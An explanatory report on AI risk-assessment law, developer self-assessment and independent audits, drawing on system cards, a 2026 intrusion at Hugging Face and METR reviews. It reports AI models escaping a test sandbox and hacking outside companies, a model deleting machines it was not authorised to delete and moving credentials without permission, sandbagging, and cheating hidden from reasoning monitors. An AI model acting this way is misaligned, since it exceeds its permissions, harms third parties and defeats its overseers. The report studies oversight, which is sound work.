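# Self-Assessment and Independent Review of AI Risk: Records, Inspection and Notices of Insufficiency

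## What an AI risk assessment is and who may carry it out

An AI risk assessment is a documented judgement of what harm an AI system could cause, how likely that harm is, and whether the safeguards are enough. Companies usually write one before they release a system and revise it when the system changes. Most AI laws leave the assessment to the organisation that builds or supplies the system, which makes it a self-assessment. Some now add an independent review, in which people outside the developer, with no stake in the result, examine the system or the developer's assessment. The competent authority is the public body with legal power to supervise and enforce the assessment duty.

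Six laws or sets of rules matter most here:

- The EU AI Act of 2024, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended in July 2026, applies the methods of product-safety law to AI and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.
- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI companies to publish their rules for handling catastrophic risk and to follow them.
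- New York's RAISE Act, whose final version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, imposes similar duties and, as the law firm Wiley explained in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.
- The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act of July 2026 adds a yearly independent audit, a step beyond California and New York, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues noted in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).
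- UK data protection law requires an organisation to assess the risks before it uses personal data in ways likely to endanger people's rights and freedoms.
- China's security assessment rules require providers of generative AI services that could sway public opinion to assess those services and submit the results to the authorities.

As of December 2026, much of this has not yet taken effect. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois Act takes effect the same day, but its audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The EU's high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

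### What counts as a risk

The laws do not all define "risk" the same way. The EU Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. That definition covers both small harms that happen every day and disasters that almost never happen.

The three American state laws deal with something much narrower and much bigger. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of these things:

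- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Information already available elsewhere in much the same form does not count, and neither does a fall in a company's share price. New York and Illinois use the same definition almost word for word. So a chatbot that gives one patient bad medical advice poses a risk under the European definition, but not a catastrophic risk under the American one.

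### What goes into an assessment and what comes out

Ostler, an invented company, is about to release a chatbot to the public. Its staff begin by describing what the chatbot does, who will use it, in which languages, and what other software it can reach. EU law defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the company describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is any other use that one could predict from ordinary human behaviour or from the system's interaction with other systems. Ostler built its chatbot for homework and general questions, but it can foresee that people will also ask about medicine doses.

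The staff then list the harms that could follow and test for them. For the dosing problem, Ostler's testers hold 400 conversations in which they try to get a dangerous answer, and count how often they succeed. They describe the safeguards, in this case a filter that spots dosing questions and sends the user to a pharmacist, and repeat the conversations with the filter on. Finally, someone with the authority to decide judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and writes down why. Without that judgement and the reasons for it, Ostler has a useful test report but not a risk assessment.

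What comes out is a document and a decision. Ostler can release the chatbot, change it and test again, or hold it back.

A frontier AI framework is a developer's written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its models, and each assessment applies those rules to a particular model. Under SB 53, the developer must describe in its framework how it sets and tests capability thresholds (the levels at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk) and how it chooses safeguards based on the results. It must also describe how it reviews the assessments and the adequacy of the safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

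The words about internal use matter because a company can run a powerful model on its own computers for months before any customer sees it. The developer sends a summary of its assessments of risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. For a new model that it deploys, the developer publishes summaries of the assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but the law does not require it to publish the full assessment.

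### Who assesses

In each of these systems, the developer makes the first assessment. Under EU law, a "provider" is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Under the American state laws, a "frontier developer" is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. The California Legislature set the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations for training, including later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must write a framework and publish summaries of their assessments.

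Before a high-risk system goes on sale in the EU, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the legal requirements. For many systems, the provider may do this without an outside assessor.

A customer may also have to assess risk, because the same chatbot can pose different risks in a school and in a hospital. If a hospital puts Ostler's chatbot on its website, UK law can require the hospital to write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the risk assessment that European and UK privacy law requires before high-risk use of personal data. The EU AI Act also requires some customers of high-risk systems, mainly public bodies and private firms that provide public services, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. In EU law the "deployer" is the customer, who uses the system under its own authority, whereas in the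 American state laws the developer "deploys" a model by making it available to others. Handing a model to an outside laboratory mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment in California, New York or Illinois.

Outside parties can also carry out assessments. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" for a range of activities in which outside parties assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI systems. A third party is not always independent. A consultant who owns shares in Ostler, for example, has a stake in the result, and the Illinois Act bars auditors with that kind of financial interest. In the EU, the outside party is often a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments.

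The state can also carry out the assessment. Its usual role is to supervise, and in the EU each country's market surveillance authority, which enforces the rules for products on sale, does this. But for certain high-risk systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, the market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body and carries out the conformity assessment.

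### Testing, reviewing and auditing

People use "assessment", "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, and it helps to ask what exactly somebody is examining.

A tester examines the model itself, by giving Ostler's chatbot questions or tasks and reporting what it did. A reviewer examines the argument in the developer's assessment, checking whether the tests were the right ones and whether the results support the conclusion. If all 400 of Ostler's test conversations were in English and the chatbot also works in Polish and Turkish, a reviewer should notice, even without using the chatbot. A compliance auditor examines the company's conduct. If Ostler has promised in its published rules that a doctor will check every safeguard on medical questions, the auditor asks for the doctor's name, the date and the notes.

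These questions can have different answers for the same product. Ostler might keep every promise in its rules and still have a chatbot that recommends dangerous doses. It might also break many of those promises even though its chatbot is harmless.

In this report, an audit is an independent review against stated criteria that ends in a signed report. The criteria vary widely. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, they are the Act's own requirements, including the developer's duty to comply with its own framework. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls, and the lead auditor signs the report. None of these duties requires the auditor to test a model.

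The criteria in *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, are much broader. The agency would have auditors ask whether the system is fit for its purpose, whether the developer has reduced the risks sufficiently, whether the data are good enough, and whether the documentation lets an evaluator answer such questions. It also describes a narrower audit that only checks whether a system and its controls are as the company claims.

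An audit may rest on anything from a week with public documents to months inside the company, so some auditors and researchers attach an assurance level. This is a grade for how much confidence the audit justifies, given the auditor's access and methods.

### From assessment to correction

An assessment can pass through five steps. Ostler's chatbot goes through all of them, though most assessments in real life stop after the second.

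1. Assess. Ostler's staff test the chatbot, judge the remaining risk acceptable and release it.
2. Record. They file the assessment, the test logs and the name of the person who approved the release, and keep them for the retention period, the time for which the company must keep a record.
3. Inspect. After a complaint from a pharmacist, the competent authority opens an inspection, which can cover records, staff, premises or the system itself. Its officials ask Ostler for the file and try the chatbot.
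4. Find insufficient. The officials see that Ostler tested only in English. They send a notice that tells the company to repeat the tests in Polish and Turkish within 60 days.
5. Correct. Ostler runs the tests, discovers that its filter misses Turkish drug names, repairs the filter and submits a new assessment.

An independent reviewer can enter during the first step, before release, or later, as in the yearly Illinois audit.

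The document in the fourth step is a notice of insufficiency, an authority's written finding that an assessment falls short, with what the company must redo and by when. The name is a general one that none of the six laws uses, and some of them have no exact equivalent.

| Law | Nearest thing to a notice of insufficiency |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A market surveillance authority's finding of non-compliance, with a demand for "corrective action"; for general-purpose models, a European Commission request to take measures |
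| California SB 53 | No separate notice; the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish or transmit a "compliant document" |
| New York RAISE Act | No separate notice for a weak assessment; the attorney general can sue on the same ground |
| Illinois Act | No separate notice for a weak assessment; the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty |
| UK data protection law | "Written advice" before the use of data begins; later an "enforcement notice", often after a preliminary one |
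| China's security assessment rules | An order to carry out the assessment again by a set date |

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) provides for notice and a hearing, but only over a separate document, the disclosure statement in which a large developer gives its owners, addresses and contacts. An Illinois auditor's list of material deviations is not a notice of insufficiency, because the auditor is a private firm with no power to order anything.

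## How developers assess their own systems

All of those remedies depend on an assessment that the developer wrote. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, shows how a developer produces one. A system card is a developer's public report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. This one covers three models: Sol, the most capable, and the smaller Terra and Luna.

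### From thresholds to a published summary

A developer first decides which abilities would be dangerous. Its staff and outside experts work out how somebody could cause a disaster with a model's help, a process called threat modelling. They set the capability thresholds at the abilities that would make the disaster much easier. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. In biology, a model is "High" if it can give novices meaningful help with creating a known severe threat. It is "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can do the whole engineering job without a human.

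Nobody can measure "meaningful help" directly, so developers use tests that stand in for it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body, describes three common approaches, and the GPT-5.6 assessment has something like each of them:

- A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one that the developer has already assessed. Once OpenAI had concluded that Sol was not Critical in cybersecurity, it concluded the same about Terra and Luna, because they were less capable.
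- A bottleneck assessment tests a skill whose absence, in the experts' view, is what holds attackers back. OpenAI's biology tests work this way, on the hypothesis that novices mainly lack hands-on laboratory skill.
- A threat simulation acts out a long stretch of an attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Sol a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Sol completed it in 7 of 10 attempts, and the earlier GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10.

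For the High level in biology, OpenAI used four tests of laboratory skill and drew a line on each.

| Test | OpenAI's line | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (350 questions) | 31%, about the 80th percentile of experts | 55.5% |
| Errors in published lab procedures (108 questions) | 54%, the 80th percentile of experts | 43.5% |
| Tacit knowledge of lab work (60 questions) | 80%, the experts' most common answers | 84.1% |
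| Errors in unpublished lab procedures (156 questions) | 36.4%, the 80th percentile of experts | 48.0% |

The models exceeded three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated all three models as High as a precaution. It also scored cautiously, counting every refusal as a correct answer in the 84.1% figure because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. Sol stayed below the threshold on all three further tests for the Critical level.

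A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because the testers may have failed to get the best out of the model. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what the models can do. This matters most when a developer wants to rule out a capability. To rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI had Sol look for weaknesses in widely used, well-defended software, in campaigns lasting several days. Sol found bugs and built parts of attacks but never produced a complete, working attack on its own, so OpenAI rated it High rather than Critical.

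Next the developer judges its safeguards. OpenAI requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its safeguards for GPT-5.6 included training the models to refuse, and software that can interrupt a dangerous answer while the model is writing it. Staff and outside testers tried to defeat them, and OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time in an automated search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Because "sufficiently" doesn't specify a number, someone at the company still has to decide when the safeguards are good enough.

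It can be hard to establish who makes the decisions after a developer assesses its own model. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the people who test a model from the people who develop it, and making clear who decides. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, noted that OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives.

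Finally, the developer publishes a summary, as SB 53 requires. The GPT-5.6 card includes some unflattering results. Sol went beyond what its user wanted more often than GPT-5.5 did, although OpenAI reports that the rates were low. In one case inside the company, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it ran the clean-up on three others.

### Internal control under the EU AI Act

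A frontier developer chooses which dangers to look for. The provider of a high-risk system in the EU has less choice, because it checks its product against requirements listed in the AI Act. Annex VI to the Act sets out internal control, the form of conformity assessment that needs no outside assessor.

Suppose that Ostler, the invented chatbot company, also sells software that ranks job applicants. Under Annex VI, its staff do three things:

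1. They verify that Ostler's quality management system complies with Article 17 of the Act. This is the company's written set of procedures for design, testing, data handling, incident reporting and so on, and it must make clear which managers and staff are responsible for what.
2. They examine the technical documentation and use it to judge whether the software meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These cover risk management, data quality, logging, instructions for customers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
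3. They verify that the way Ostler really designed and developed the software, and its plan for monitoring the software after sale, match the documentation.

Ostler then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE marking on the product and can sell it. If Ostler later modifies the software substantially, it must repeat the procedure.

The last check is easy to overlook, but it's useful because a file can describe a careful process that never took place. If the documentation records a test on 5,000 past applications and the engineers remember testing only 500, Ostler has to resolve the discrepancy before anyone signs.

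Even here, the provider has a good deal of freedom. The Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. Ostler, for example, might decide that its software's wrongful rejection rate for women may exceed the rate for men by at most two percentage points. Having to choose that figure before seeing the results constrains Ostler, but under Annex VI no outsider has to agree with it before the software goes on sale.

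### The case for self-assessment

The developer knows the most about its system. Its staff chose the training data, watched the model fail in a hundred small ways and know which fixes are fragile. A visitor with a month and a list of questions will not catch up. SB 53 relies on this: as the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains, the law trusts frontier companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies get the power to check. (Two of the people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.)

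Developers also have data that they could not easily share with anyone else. Before releasing Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow the company to use their data, had Sol rewrite the final reply in each, and counted the replies that broke its policies. It estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's replies would break its harassment policy. This test is much closer to real use than invented questions are, but an outsider would have to read a great many private conversations to run it.

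A developer can also respond to problems faster than an outside reviewer. It can test an unfinished model during training and, if a result is worrying, change the training the next day. An outside reviewer who first sees the model two weeks before release can do little more than ask for a delay.

Security is another reason for developers to test their own systems. Each outside tester with deep access adds a place from which a model, or an unpatched software vulnerability it has found, could leak. Test questions can also leak, and models may then learn the answers in training. Partly for this reason, OpenAI has kept one of its biology tests within the company and its partner, so a good score on it is still evidence of a model's ability.

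The strongest argument for self-assessment is probably that the engineers who find a problem can also fix it, and fixing it is easiest early on. OpenAI had previously relied on extra instructions to stop its models from overwriting users' work. It trained the GPT-5.6 models not to overwrite it, and Sol then did about as well as GPT-5.5 without the extra instructions. An outside examiner who arrived at the end could have reported the fault, but would not have redesigned the training.

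### The case against it

A company that holds back a finished model loses money and may lose its lead. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) object in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, an opinion piece for Fortune, that the companies racing to build the most powerful models also evaluate their safety, decide which failures matter and determine what the public should know. They contrast these companies with Boeing, which does not decide alone whether its aircraft may fly. Both support a bill in Congress that would license outside verifiers, so they are not neutral, but the conflict of interest they describe is clear.

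Some evidence suggests that the pressure has an effect. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The companies assess their models against these rules, which they rewrote as the models became more capable.

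The freedom to choose tests and thresholds is harder to judge. In one of OpenAI's three biology tests for the Critical level, a model predicts how well variants of a virus shell, of a kind scientists use to deliver genes, will package genetic material. OpenAI "preliminarily" set the threshold at 0.600, with advice from inside and outside the company, and Sol scored 0.529. That threshold may be right, but OpenAI chose it, and Sol would have crossed a threshold of 0.500. Developers need this freedom because tests become outdated as models improve, but a dishonest developer could use it to stay just under every threshold, and its published summaries might look much the same as an honest developer's.

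Other industries limit the problem by setting the criteria first. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe the usual order in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*: an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable, then identifies the risks, analyses them, compares them with the criteria and reduces them until they are acceptable. They conclude that frontier AI practice often departs from established risk management and may undermine it. They also found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, which leaves those organisations unable to test for misuses they have not identified.

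The third worry is selective reporting, which can happen without anyone lying. After OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion discussed below, Anthropic reviewed its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, during testing, because a contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Freedman and Hadfield point out that nobody had detected this at the time. Anthropic therefore could not have reported the intrusions before its review, and it had little reason to look for them until OpenAI's announcement.

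### What only the company can supply

*An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) addresses both sides of this argument. The article, by UCLA law professor Andrew Selbst, concerns laws that would make companies assess the social harms of their algorithms, such as discrimination in hiring, before using them.

Such a law aims to make the people who build a system think about harm early, while the system is still easy to change. It also aims to produce documents that the public and later lawmakers can use, since outsiders know little about how private companies design these systems. Both aims depend on expertise and information that only the company has. Selbst concludes that companies will always have some practical discretion over the assessment, and that the law will work only if they cooperate willingly.

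The article qualifies this apparent support for self-assessment by considering what companies do with their discretion. Their desire to make a profit and avoid being sued will shape how they carry out the assessment. Selbst therefore expects the first aim, early and serious thought about harm, to be difficult to achieve in the short term. The second has better prospects, because lawmakers can learn something even from imperfectly kept documents.

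The argument gives a good reason to make the company write the assessment, but no reason to accept the company's conclusion. People on both sides tend to treat these as the same question. Only Ostler can say which data it used, but that does not make Ostler the best judge of whether 400 test conversations were enough.

The premise has also weakened a little since 2021, because developers are no longer the only ones with expertise about AI risk. The UK AI Security Institute tested Sol's hacking ability, and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested its abilities in biology. The advantage developers still have is mostly information and access, and a law can compel them to share both.

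Selbst does not think that using outside assessors would solve the problem, because private assessors would probably depend on the industry for their income and might get more business if they were known to be friendly. The article's main lesson for regulators is that they should learn how technology companies work and ask for documents that fit the way engineers already build and test. Companies will write less frank assessments if earlier ones become the main evidence in lawsuits, and no law fully avoids this problem.

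### Evidence on quality

In the Summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute tried to judge how good nine developers' assessments are in practice. It collected public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five returned. Seven outside experts then read the evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and gave each company letter grades in the areas they knew.

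Six of the indicators concern risk assessment. Three cover internal testing: whether the company tests for dangerous capabilities, how openly it explains its methods for drawing those capabilities out, and whether it runs human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on how much a model helps people do harm. The other three cover independent review of the company's evaluations, external testing before release, and rewards for outsiders who report faults.

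Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment. Meta got a D+ and xAI a D-, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai all failed. The reviewers found three gaps that nearly all the companies shared:

- None had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the index covered.
- Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its own safety evaluations.
- The companies had done too little to examine the risks of using models internally. OpenAI was the only one to explain how external testing related to internal use, and it said that outsiders had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

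The grades have limits. The institute could not verify what companies said and assumed that official reports were true. It acknowledges that it often cannot tell a company that does little from one that discloses little. DeepSeek, which did not return the survey, could have received its F for either reason. Z.ai returned the survey and still failed, so not responding does not fully explain the failing grades. The experts had no fixed weights for the indicators, and not all of them graded every area. The institute published only the averages, so outsiders cannot see how far the experts disagreed. The institute also campaigns on AI, and one of its 37 indicators, though not one of the six on risk assessment, is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe.

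The gaps the companies share are better evidence than the letters. A company that had paid for a serious independent review would have strong reason to mention it. Nine companies mention almost none, so probably few such reviews exist.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) compared developers' evaluations of AI models with those of outsiders. It drew on 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, 183 evaluations published after release, and interviews with developers. It covered bias, privacy, environmental impact, the treatment of workers and other social impacts, but not catastrophic risk. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time in some areas, including bias and environmental impact. Outside researchers covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously.

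This is a study of reports, so it cannot show how much testing went unpublished. A developer may measure bias carefully and never publish the results. The outside evaluations are not a fair sample either, since researchers study the models that interest them and publish when they find something.

In interviews, developers said they often gave disclosure a low priority unless it helped to sell the product or a regulation required it. Only the developer can report some facts with authority, such as where the training data came from or what the company paid its content moderators. Outsiders did well on everything they could test from outside, while developers neglected much of what only they could supply, which is very close to what Selbst predicted.

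### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models when they escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to an internal-only research model comparable in scale to Sol. Sol played a smaller part, copying some private test data into a public dataset.

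OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 system card on 9 July, within days of these events, so its assessment can be compared with what happened. The card covered Sol's hacking ability at length and reported results from ExploitGym, the test the models were taking when they broke out, though OpenAI set no danger threshold on it. The card also warned about the kind of behaviour involved. In simulations of OpenAI's own coding work, Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as getting around security controls. In one real case, it had found stored login credentials and moved them to another machine without permission.

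The card's stated scope was the three models OpenAI was releasing, so it did not cover the internal model that did most of the damage. OpenAI may well have assessed that model in unpublished documents, such as the summaries on internal use that SB 53 requires. But a member of the public who read the whole card would not have known that the internal model existed.

OpenAI also ran these tests without the safeguards it applies to its products and without its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It later found that the standard ChatGPT set-up could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. It concluded that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. A rating of Sol with its safeguards on was therefore weak evidence about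 a similar model with most of them off.

None of this proves that OpenAI was wrong to rate Sol below Critical, since another model did most of the hacking. Writing for the research group Epoch AI, Barry (2026) says in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and hacking tests had already led the group to expect frontier models to be capable of such an attack. But OpenAI did misjudge which of its work was riskiest. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest. The computing power that monitoring requires may have played a part, because OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much as the work it monitors.

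The case complicates the argument that developers know their systems best. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed a model reaching the internet when it should not have. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. Some of the company's employees therefore had knowledge that the people who needed it lacked. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, working only from public documents and survey answers up to early June, had already identified internal use as something developers were not examining enough.

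Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected the activity on its own side. This makes it less clear that the public would have learned nothing without OpenAI's goodwill, which is what Freedman and Hadfield suggest. The public did need OpenAI to reveal the cause, which the company announced on 21 July.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. It now requires monitoring whenever a model as capable as Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company also plans to revise its Preparedness Framework.

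A smaller discrepancy concerns how OpenAI scored ExploitGym. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that a model passes a task only if a judge confirms that it exploited the intended weakness. In its August account of the incident, OpenAI wrote that its internal scoring did not include this check. The two documents may describe different runs of the test, but readers cannot tell. An inspector with the test logs could probably find out within a few hours.

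## What independent reviewers do and how much access they need

An outside reviewer could settle the question about ExploitGym only if OpenAI gave them access to its logs. Most outside review of AI likewise depends on the developer for access. The developer can usually influence what the reviewer examines, how long the review lasts and how much the public learns.

### What outsiders can check

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes three functions of outside assessment. In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's own work. In a robustness assessment, they test the same claim as the developer, using methods they choose themselves. In supplementation, they provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

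Suppose a developer claims that its new model does not help novices make a biological weapon. The main evidence is a test of 300 questions about laboratory work, on which the model scored just below the danger threshold. A reviewer can try to confirm the claim in three ways:

- In replication testing, the reviewer runs the 300 questions again with the same prompts and scoring. This can expose a scoring error, or a score that jumps when someone rewords the prompt slightly. Rerunning everything is expensive, so reviewers more often pick results that are surprising or close to a threshold, as this one is.
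- In a methodology review, the reviewer studies the design of the test. The questions may measure general knowledge of microbiology rather than the practical skill that novices lack. They may also assume that every user has the same training.
- In a holistic review, the reviewer follows the argument from the evidence to the decision. If the developer also relies on a filter that blocks dangerous answers, the reviewer asks for evidence that the filter works, and whether the claim would survive if it failed.

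Replicating a test's score and reviewing its design can each miss a serious fault. A reviewer can replicate the score of a test that measures the wrong skill, and someone who only reads the design won't notice a bug in the software that ran the test.

For a robustness assessment, the outsiders put the 300 questions aside and might write their own test or attack the filter as a malicious user would. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes an exercise close to this. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biology experts used a version of the model that answers any request. They worked through complete scenarios of their own and scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. This exercise could show whether a model helps someone get from one step to the next, which a list of separate questions cannot easily do. But the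 experts still had to guess what a novice would manage. OpenAI also used their scores in its own assessment, so the exercise was partly supplementation.

A developer that hires a virologist to write the 300 questions is using supplementation alone. The virologist may improve the assessment a great deal, but the developer still judges the result. So when a published summary mentions outside evaluators, readers need to know what their role was.

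The Frontier Model Forum suggests that confirming a few points may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold, while a model near one may also need robustness testing. But how near the model appears to be depends on the developer's own tests, which a reviewer would want to check.

Sometimes outsiders cannot realistically run a test themselves. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations outside the big AI companies have the equipment to do this. OpenAI instead gave outside assessors several weeks to review its methods and results. It changed the final training process in response to their comments, published the recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

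### What each kind of access can reveal

Most outside assessments still rely on public information and on products that anyone can use, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Deeper access lets a reviewer find different errors:

- Through the public interface, a reviewer uses the product as a customer would and can find safeguards that fail in ordinary use. If the model refuses a question about pathogens, though, the reviewer cannot tell whether it knows the answer.
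- With a version that has no safeguards, the reviewer can find out. OpenAI let outside testers in cybersecurity and biology try its models both with and without safeguards, to measure the abilities underneath.
- Reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, can reveal sandbagging, which means doing badly on a test on purpose. The score alone may look the same whether the model failed or pretended to fail.
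- Model internals include the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A reviewer who has them can train the model further and see whether an ability appears that ordinary prompting did not bring out.
- Internal documents and data show how the company reached its results. They can reveal a miscounted answer, a check that failed to run, or a private estimate less reassuring than the public one. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, came across all three at Anthropic.
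- Staff interviews can reveal that a written account does not match what people did.

Interviews may be the most important part of a review. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Scientific American, September 2026) that auditors primarily need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents can get as little done as an auditor with none.

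### Four levels of assurance

Reviewers have to take the company's word for anything they cannot check. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade audits largely by how much the auditor takes on trust.

| Level | What the auditor does and what remains on trust | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company; can speak mainly about a particular system | Frontier AI in general, as a starting point |
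| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | The most advanced developers, as a near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Pilot projects; not yet feasible as a routine |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Later pilot projects; not yet feasible as a routine |

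For example, a company might state that nobody trained its model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. At AAL-1, an auditor might accept a written assurance. At AAL-2, the auditor might compare the statement with the training records and question some engineers. At AAL-4, the auditor would need evidence that would hold up even if managers had altered the records and coached the engineers.

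Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can do harm without being sold. An internal model carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion, which supports their argument.

They also want different parts of an audit to happen at different intervals. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture in depth from time to time, return after a major release or serious incident, and use automated checks for software that changes daily.

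Several contributors to the proposal belong to organisations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in more auditing. They nevertheless say that the best auditing practice in January 2026 reached only AAL-1, the lowest level.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes risk reports in which it argues at length that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of these reports. Anthropic volunteered for the reviews, and a company with weaker assessments might not, so they provide little evidence about the rest of the industry.

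| Subject and publication date | Time | What METR saw | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | About 10 weeks | Unredacted report, an internal review, samples of test data, written answers, one formal staff interview | Risk was low |
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 3 weeks | Unredacted report, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Risk was very low but not negligible |
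| Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 (May 2026) | About 7 weeks | Supplementary evidence, an internal review, survey questions | Risk was very low, but the evidence in the report was inadequate |
| Automated research by models as of 15 July (November 2026) | 11 weeks, as part of a wider study | Private report, internal data, about 15 staff interviews | Risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

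METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion about risk every time. What changed along the way is more informative.

In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), "sabotage" means that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. For the review, Anthropic first completed an assurance checklist of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on. One assumption was that training had not punished the model for writing about misbehaviour in its reasoning. If training punishes a model for writing that it intends to cheat, the model may keep cheating but stop writing about it. People who monitor its reasoning would then see nothing wrong.

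Anthropic at first indicated that the amount of this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR only had to ask a follow-up question of people who could look up the answer, which required no special access to the model.

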